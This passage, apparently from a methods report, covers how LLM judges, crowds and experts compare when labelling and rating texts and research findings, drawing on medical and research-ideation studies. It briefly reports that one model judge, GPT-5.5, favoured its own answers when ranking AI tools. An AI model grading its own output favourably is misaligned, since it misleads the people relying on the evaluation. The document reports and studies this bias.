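Say the loop has estimated a base rate of 20%. One judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and two others have 0.6 and 0.8. The first judge marks a text "yes" and the others mark it "no". These answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, if the predicate is true of the text, and 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.032, if it is false. After weighting by the base rate, the probability that it is true is

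(0.2 × 0.144) / (0.2 × 0.144 + 0.8 × 0.032) ≈ 0.53

A majority vote would have given "no". In the loop, the better judge's "yes" multiplies the odds that the predicate is true by 18, while the other two answers together divide them by 4. The net increase is just enough to outweigh the low base rate.

The calculation multiplies the judges' probabilities, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states more precisely that, once we know the true label, one judge's answer should give no further information about another's. Judges who don't know the same slang term violate this assumption because they can misread the same claims.

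In a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 20 mention a benzodiazepine. Twelve of these use familiar names, and eight use a slang term that none of the judges knows. Every judge marks the twelve "yes" and everything else "no". The loop starts from a unanimous vote, so every judge agrees with it on every text, and the loop stops. It estimates a base rate of 12% and perfect judges, although the true rate is 20% and the judges' sensitivity is 60%. No other estimates fit the answers better, so neither more texts nor more rounds would reveal the error.

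Panels of language models have the same weakness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of a system for children's doctors in which the language-model judges agreed with each other more than with physicians. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, the loop counts their agreement as two pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

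A few expert labels can reveal an error that the judges share. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the loop's starting values for two language models. Later rounds can still move the estimates away from good starting values, so it seems safer to keep the expert labels fixed throughout. If the experts' sample includes some of the slang texts, the judges' estimated sensitivity will fall, though the loop won't identify the other texts they missed.

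Expert labels can also be used to adjust how much weight each judge gets. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that a limited set of expert labels was usually more useful for calibrating a whole panel of models than for choosing the most accurate few.

### How language models compare with experts

Language models now produce many of the cheap labels. A model's agreement with experts is hard to interpret by itself, because experts also disagree with each other, as physicians did on more than a fifth of HealthBench items. The most informative studies measure how often the model agrees with experts and how often experts agree with each other on the same material.

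Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with them by four percentage points in each field, which may amount to a single question out of 25.

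The written reasons suggest why the psychologists and GPT-4 differed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and instead repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client.

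Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same questions to ten lay people per field, who agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. The researchers did not report how often the lay people agreed with the experts. In dietetics, that rate could be anywhere from 44% to 84% given the published figures, so we can't tell whether lay people or GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians more often.

Two newer studies are more favourable to models, partly because their tasks differed. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three models read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the AI doctor had given in to the patient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians and a panel of models scored health assistants on six qualities, and the researchers counted how often two scores were within one point.

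| Study and task | Models with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, better answer in dietetics | 64% | 75% |
| Szymanski and colleagues, better answer in mental health | 60% | 72% |
| *SycoEval-EM*, gave in to the patient | kappa 0.94 and 0.96 | kappa 0.94 |
| *PatientAgentBench*, scores within one point | 79–93% | 63–93% |

A high overall figure can hide a category that the models never use. The physicians in *SycoEval-EM* thought that the AI doctor had avoided the issue in 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations, but the panel of models never chose that label. Using only the panel's labels would have missed any finding about avoidance.

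Agreement also varies between questions within a study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgements of replies to people showing signs of psychosis with clinicians' consensus. The models' majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, about the same as the best single model's 0.75. For individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five models reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and concludes that each criterion needs its own test against physicians.

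Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. In the 13 studies that reported a simple agreement rate between LLM judges and experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The lowest rate came from deciding whether a biomedical term matched a concept exactly, was broader or narrower, or was unrelated, which is close to what a technical predicate requires. Agreement also depends on the choice of reference label. One model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

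Models seem least reliable when they have to rank or approve whole answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), three leading models compared AI tools without a rubric. They generally agreed with specialists on which tool was best but ranked the other tools differently. The correlation between their rankings and the specialists', on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers. For the models' combined ranking, the correlation was −0.07.

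Model judges can also be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two independent clinicians judge whether 50 replies handled uncertainty appropriately. One approved 52% and the other 70%. Four models approved from 66% to 84%, so at least one was more lenient than both clinicians.

Models do much better when they only have to find something in a text, the kind of judgement D5's validity measure uses. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses from medical replies and recorded whether one reply had echoed another. A clinician checked the results and found precision of at least 0.95 and recall of at least 0.96 on every such task. With only one clinician checking, agreement between experts could not be measured.

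Gartland and colleagues' crowd probably had a sensitivity of about 0.62 on similarly literal questions. The texts were different, so the comparison isn't fair, but a good current model probably comes closer to experts than an unscreened crowd does when the question is what a text says. That advantage may shrink with obscure terms. In Carpenter and colleagues' experiment with disguised drug names, the models missed about four in ten opioid tweets. None of these studies shows whether lay people or models come closer to experts when judging quality or safety.

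### Rubrics that experts write and models apply

With a rubric, experts do their work at the start of a project. They write a list of criteria that a reader can mark as met or not met, and a model then checks every text against each one. For "mentions a psychedelic drug", the rubric might list the drugs that count, exclude MDMA, and accept "acid" only when the sentence is about taking it.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this procedure to grade 3,474 of the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results. It applied 41,180 criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, with a median of 12 per summary. About 29,000 described something the summary should contain, and the rest described something it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request. At one minute per criterion, a physician would need almost 700 hours to do the same work.

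The researchers compared the grader with physicians' own grades on 3,000 HealthBench answers. The average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" was 0.71. Physicians judge about 77% of these criteria to be met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a model gave exactly the same grade as individual experts about 80% of the time. Neither figure is high enough for a model's grades to replace the experts', so experts still need to label a random sample, which can be used to correct the model's results.

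Written criteria can make models more consistent without making them match experts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) asked two successive models from the same family to grade the clinical importance of 171 test items without a rubric, and they agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, physicians and models gave the same grade to 25 of 32 items and never differed by more than one grade. But the rubric led models to give higher grades. In a related check, *One note in three* (2026), models using the rubric graded seven items as critical, and the physician who had written the rubric agreed on only three.

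A rubric covers only what its authors thought of. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written medical note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If no criterion covers follow-up instructions, the note passes, however accurately the model applies the other criteria. The experts' list would likewise miss a new drug name that became popular a month after they finished it.

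Adding a general criterion such as "the note is complete" may not solve this. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite research in which eight designs for language-model judges were only slightly better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Detection improved when the model checked the facts in the conversation against the note one at a time. To find an omission, a judge needs to know what the note should contain, which it can't learn from the note alone. This is less of a problem for D5's predicates, because the text itself contains the evidence.

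Changes to the instructions can matter as much as changes to the criteria. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, rewording only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A team should therefore fix the model version, prompt and rubric before the pilot and repeat the pilot if any of them changes. It should also not choose between discovery systems on the rubric's scores alone, because the winning system may just make more of the mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

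### Which texts to send to an expert

Experts can do more good by reading texts where the cheap label is likely to be wrong and a mistake would be costly. A team can send a text to an expert whenever

probability that the cheap label is wrong × cost of that mistake > cost of an expert reading

An expert who is paid $20 an hour and takes half a minute per text costs about 17 cents per text. Suppose a team is looking for reports of seizures and considers a missed report as bad as losing $10 and a false alarm as bad as losing $1. It is then worth paying an expert to read any text labelled "no" if the label has more than a 1.7% chance of being wrong, but a text labelled "yes" only if that chance is above 17%.

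The pilot can supply these probabilities. If 12 of the 100 pilot texts with a split vote had the wrong label, a split vote means roughly a 12% chance of error. A model's stated confidence also needs to be checked against the pilot results, because a model that reports 90% confidence may be right 75% of the time. People's impressions of difficulty are a poor substitute for measured error rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians agreed much less about how hard a question was (Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21) than about whether an answer was correct.

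This rule can't catch mistakes that look certain, such as a unanimous "no" to a text full of unfamiliar slang. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that experts also read a random sample of unflagged cases, including those on which the judges agreed. The experts shouldn't see the cheaper judges' label first. In a mammography study that the researchers cite, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

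The random sample is also necessary for estimating a rate, because the texts sent for being doubtful are not typical of the rest. Take a collection of 10,000 texts in which the rule sends 800 to an expert. The expert also reads a random 5% of the other 9,200, or 460 texts. In those 460, the expert finds nine confident misses and two confident false alarms, a net gain of seven true cases. Each text in the sample stands for 20, so the team adds 140 to the number of true cases in the unread part. The final count is

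the expert's "yes" labels among the 800 + the cheap "yes" labels among the 9,200 + 140

The expert reads 1,260 texts in about 10.5 hours instead of 10,000 in 83, but the added 140 has a margin of error of roughly 130 because it is based on only eleven mistakes. A team that wants a more precise count would need to enlarge the random sample, since sending the expert a larger number of doubtful texts would do little to find confident mistakes.

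Finding no mistakes in a sample is informative only if the sample is large enough. If an expert reads k random texts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/k, at the 95% confidence level. For 460 texts, that is 0.65%. An error rate that low hardly matters if the predicate is true of 20% of texts, but if it is true of only 1%, those errors could include most of the true cases.

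A finding that compares two collections needs a random sample from each. When the expert finds a confident mistake, it is worth searching both collections for the same wording. If the word "bars" caused a miss, every other text containing it can go to the expert, or back to the crowd with a new glossary entry. The team should then draw a new random sample from the remaining texts, because it can no longer use the first one to estimate how many mistakes are left.

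## Judging whether a finding is relevant, new and important

Expert labels and random samples can show that a difference between two collections is real, but the finding may still be worthless. Zhong and colleagues explain that a finding must be meaningful as well as valid, using the example of someone who compares news from 2008 with news from 2007 to learn how the topics changed. The predicate "contains news from 2008" is true of every text in one collection and none in the other, so its V is 1, the highest possible value, but the reader learns nothing from it.

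### Three scores from 0 to 2

They score each finding 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities:

- **Relevance** is how directly the finding bears on the user's goal.
- **Novelty** is how hard the finding would have been to think of. The test is whether someone who knew the goal could have come up with it in five minutes without seeing the texts.
- **Significance** is how much someone with that goal would gain from learning it for the first time.

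Their own examples come from essays, airline reviews and shopping. The table applies the scale to invented findings for a doctor comparing the side effects of two antidepressants. Each predicate is true more often of the reports on drug A than of those on drug B.

| Quality | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | "mentions the price of the drug" | "mentions carrying water everywhere" | "mentions a dry mouth" |
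| Novelty | "mentions drug A by name" | "mentions feeling sleepy" | "mentions that coffee tastes of metal" |
| Significance | "complains about the drug" | "mentions feeling unwell after a dose" | "describes fainting on standing up" |

Carrying water may be a sign of a side effect, though it isn't one itself. Sleepiness is easy to guess but still needs confirming. A doctor can act on fainting, for instance by checking blood pressure or choosing drug B for a frail patient. A finding can score 2 on one quality and 0 on another. For example, dry mouth is relevant but would surprise few psychiatrists.

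Raters assume that the finding is true. Zhong and colleagues point out that "something can travel faster than light" would be meaningful if true, however implausible it is. This rule lets raters judge a finding's worth separately from its validity, but it ignores the size of the difference, a limitation that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor would care more about 20 extra reports of fainting per hundred than about two, so raters should also see V.

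Scoring findings one at a time also hides repetition. In one comparison of airline reviews, D5 produced one finding about rude, unprofessional staff and another about rude, unhelpful staff. Both could score 2, although the second adds almost nothing. A team should therefore merge duplicates before counting good findings.

### Five kinds of rater, 400 findings

Zhong and colleagues used the relevance score to test whether GPT-3 proposes better findings when given the user's goal. For each of 100 problems, they took two candidate findings that it had proposed with the goal and two proposed without it. Three of the authors rated all 400 without knowing which had been proposed with the goal. Crowd workers and three language models then rated the same findings.

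| Rater | Average with goal | Average without goal | Rank correlation with authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 1.68 | 1.20 | – |
| Crowd workers | 1.56 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Claude 1.3 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 0.45 |

All five kinds of rater preferred the findings made with the goal, which is good evidence that knowing the goal helps. But the crowd's ratings of individual findings barely agreed with the authors'. Averaging across 200 findings of each kind cancels much of the noise in the ratings, but someone deciding whether to pursue one finding has only that finding's noisy rating.

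A crowd can identify the better system and still be nearly useless for choosing single findings. As a rough calculation, if ratings follow a bell curve without ties and a team keeps the half of the findings that the crowd rates higher, about 53% of these would also be in the authors' upper half, compared with 50% if the team chose at random. The figure would be 65% with GPT-4's ratings, and 76% when one author's ratings predict another's.

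Even when comparing systems, the crowd only narrowly detected a difference. The gap between the workers' average ratings for the two systems was a quarter of the gap between the authors' averages, with a p-value of 0.04. With half as many findings and the same gap, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The workers could easily miss a smaller difference between two systems.

The authors' ratings are an imperfect reference too. They were not experts in most of the fields, and they wrote the goals by guessing what specialists would want to know. Their agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.56 for relevance, 0.46 for significance and 0.37 for novelty. The correlation of 0.10 therefore shows that crowd workers disagreed with machine-learning researchers, but a specialist such as a pharmacologist might have disagreed with both. The crowd rated only relevance, so the comparison doesn't show how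 it would have done on significance and novelty, where the authors agreed less.

Novelty is especially hard for people outside a field to judge, because the five-minute test depends on what the rater knows. A pharmacist who hears that drug A is anticholinergic will immediately think of dry mouth, blurred vision and constipation, and score all three 0. A lay rater might score blurred vision 2. For the same reason, D5's discoveries that were "previously unknown to the authors" may be familiar to specialists. Zhong and colleagues accept that importance depends on a field's unwritten norms, and compare their rubric to peer-review guidelines, since reading those isn't enough to make someone an outstanding reviewer.

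### Medical experts rate generated hypotheses

*HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) presents a small language model that receives a chain of medical abstracts, each from a paper that cites the one before. The model works out which papers really build on each other and proposes a hypothesis for a new study. Ten experts with medical or scientific training, including four doctors, rated the hypotheses from 15 chains on scales from 1 to 5. An LLM judge scored the same hypotheses.

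| Quality | Experts' average | LLM judge's average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.88 | 3.28 | 0.57 |
| Impact | 3.69 | 3.42 | 0.51 |
| Originality | 3.21 | 2.91 | 0.18 |
| Feasibility | 4.22 | 3.20 | −0.08 |

The experts rated only HypER's hypotheses, so we can't tell whether a human researcher's hypotheses would have scored higher or lower than 3.21 for originality. Vasu and colleagues also used an LLM judge to score HypER and GPT-4o, and the two were almost equal for originality (3.01 and 3.00). But the judge's originality scores had correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.18). That correlation is based on 15 hypotheses, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6.

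One hypothesis was that care by nurses and community health workers would bring lasting improvements in blood sugar for people with diabetes in poorer areas. It received 4 out of 5 for originality, although the expert feedback mentioned a 2024 study on the same theme. Vasu and colleagues take that study as a sign that the hypothesis is relevant and feasible, since the model had no access to it. This is reasonable, but the study also makes the hypothesis less new. The experts had to judge originality against the articles in the chain, so a hypothesis could score well even if someone had already published it elsewhere. A check of novelty should therefore include a literature search.

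Another hypothesis proposed giving a probiotic to people with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, to reduce their respiratory infections. The team had deliberately put unrelated papers into the chain behind it. An expert objected that the idea mixed two different diseases, but the hypothesis still scored 5 for feasibility. Trials of poorly motivated ideas are often easy to run, so a high feasibility score is weak evidence that a trial is worth running.

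### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A high rating predicts that a finding will matter. A team at Stanford tested such predictions on ideas for research into language models. The ideas propose new work, whereas D5's findings describe existing data, but in both cases raters have to judge novelty and importance before anyone has done the follow-up work.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and used a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce ideas on the same seven topics. Seventy-nine specialists wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, did not differ detectably. The human ideas may not have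 been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot.

The reviewers agreed little about individual ideas. The team repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and tested whether one group's scores could identify the ideas that the other group had ranked in the top and bottom quarters. The scores did so 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for reviews of papers submitted to a leading conference. Specialists' ratings, like those of D5's crowd, can therefore show a clear difference on average even when raters barely agree on individual items.

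Language models did no better. The best LLM judge matched the reviewers' ranking 53.3% of the time. The same judge picked the accepted paper from a pair 71.4% of the time when the team tested it on conference papers rewritten as proposals, so its success there did not carry over to new ideas. One researcher also chose 49 AI ideas by hand, and only 17 of these were among the judge's 49. Reviewers gave the hand-picked set an average overall score of 5.34 and the judge's set 4.85. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research suggesting that paper reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with experts' reviews, which may be one reason for the judge's poor results.

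In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and wrote short papers, which 58 specialists reviewed without knowing whose idea each was.

| Average score, 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
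|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower on all four afterwards. The final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' did. Stricter reviewing of finished papers can't fully explain this, because the human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

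An idea's first score was also clearly not a strong guide to its final score. The rank correlations between the two ranged from −0.39 for the excitement scores of AI ideas to 0.18 for those of human ideas. With about 20 ideas in each group, the study could have missed a moderate link.

The written reviews help to explain why. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that the idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed large improvements. Reviewers of the finished papers could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Reviewers had liked one AI idea because it proposed that native speakers evaluate a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human studies in six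 AI ideas this way, but Si and colleagues found that excluding those ideas did not change the main result.

Experts could make the same mistake with a medical finding. A rater might judge "Describes fainting on standing up" to be important because they imagine that drug A causes the fainting. The finding would seem much less important if follow-up showed that doctors prescribe drug A to older patients, who faint more often anyway.

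Both studies covered only research on new ways of prompting language models, and both used a model from 2024. Newer models may propose ideas that hold up better, but reviewers would not necessarily find it easier to predict which ones will work.

### Checking a whole research report

Some newer systems not only propose a finding but also write a report interpreting it. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports. Every statement in these reports cites either a paper or the code that produced it.

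In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They then marked each statement "supported" or "refuted". The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

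| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure is high mainly because more than half the statements described data analysis. Interpretations were right much less often, although with only 19 of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations are also what most readers want from a report. If a conclusion rests on one statement of each of the three kinds and errors are independent, all three will be right only about 41% of the time.

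Kosmos's analysis of cooled mouse brains shows how an interpretation can go further than the data. Its estimates of how 15 substances had changed were almost identical to those of the researchers who collected the data. Kosmos also concluded that the brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because the measurements gave the amount of each substance at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the problem, but an expert in metabolism could spot it.

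Hiding Kosmos's evidence kept the evaluators from deferring to it. But an evaluator who used a different, defensible method could mark a sound statement "refuted". If the evaluator found no evidence for or against a statement, neither label fits well. Kosmos's developers also chose the reports, so the 79.4% may not apply to another user's data.

The audit measured accuracy, and a separate exercise assessed worth. Academic groups that had collaborated with the developers of Kosmos estimated that one full run did work that would have taken them about six months. They rated its valuable findings as moderately to completely novel. But there were only seven estimates of the time saved, and the groups knew they were rating Kosmos. Specialists reviewing blind had also been enthusiastic about AI ideas that later disappointed, so these ratings need follow-up too.

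### Do experts favour the familiar?

Experts who judge a finding's importance may dismiss it because it conflicts with what they were taught, and the findings they reject might be the most valuable.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, reviewers' overall scores rose with their scores for novelty (a correlation of 0.73) and excitement (0.85), and were almost unrelated to their scores for feasibility (0.10). The reviewers therefore showed no general dislike of novelty. But they were rating new techniques in a field they knew, and the average novelty score was below 6 out of 10, so the result doesn't show how a specialist would treat a finding that contradicts accepted pharmacology.

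D5's rule that raters should assume a finding is true helps keep their doubts about it from affecting their judgments of its importance. A cardiologist who doubts that an antidepressant causes fainting can still say that it would matter a great deal if it did. The team can ask separately how likely the finding is to be true, and the cardiologist's knowledge of other drugs is useful evidence for that question.

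Averaging scores can also lead a team to overlook unusual findings. If three experts score one finding 2, 0 and 0 and another 1, 1 and 1, the second has the higher average. But the first may be valuable in a way that only one of the three had the background to recognise. The team should read that expert's reasons before dropping the finding.

A stronger reply to the objection is that later tests, not ratings, should settle importance. Si and colleagues' results support this well, since early ratings predicted so little. But testing is expensive. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, their 43 researchers cost about $114,000, excluding computing and reviewing. A clinical trial of a single side effect could cost far more. Ratings are one way to choose which few of D5's 3,296 findings to test.

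A test may also not settle whether a finding is important. A trial could show that drug A makes two more patients in a hundred faint, but doctors and patients would still have to decide whether that outweighs the drug's benefits. Even in the follow-up study, the final measure was another set of reviewers' scores, though these reviewers could base their scores on results.

If a team tests only the findings that experts rate highly, it will never learn which findings the experts wrongly rejected. A team that can run ten tests might use seven on the highest-rated findings and three on findings drawn at random from the rest. Three tests are weak evidence, but if the random picks do as well as the experts' choices over several rounds, the ratings are not helping the team choose.
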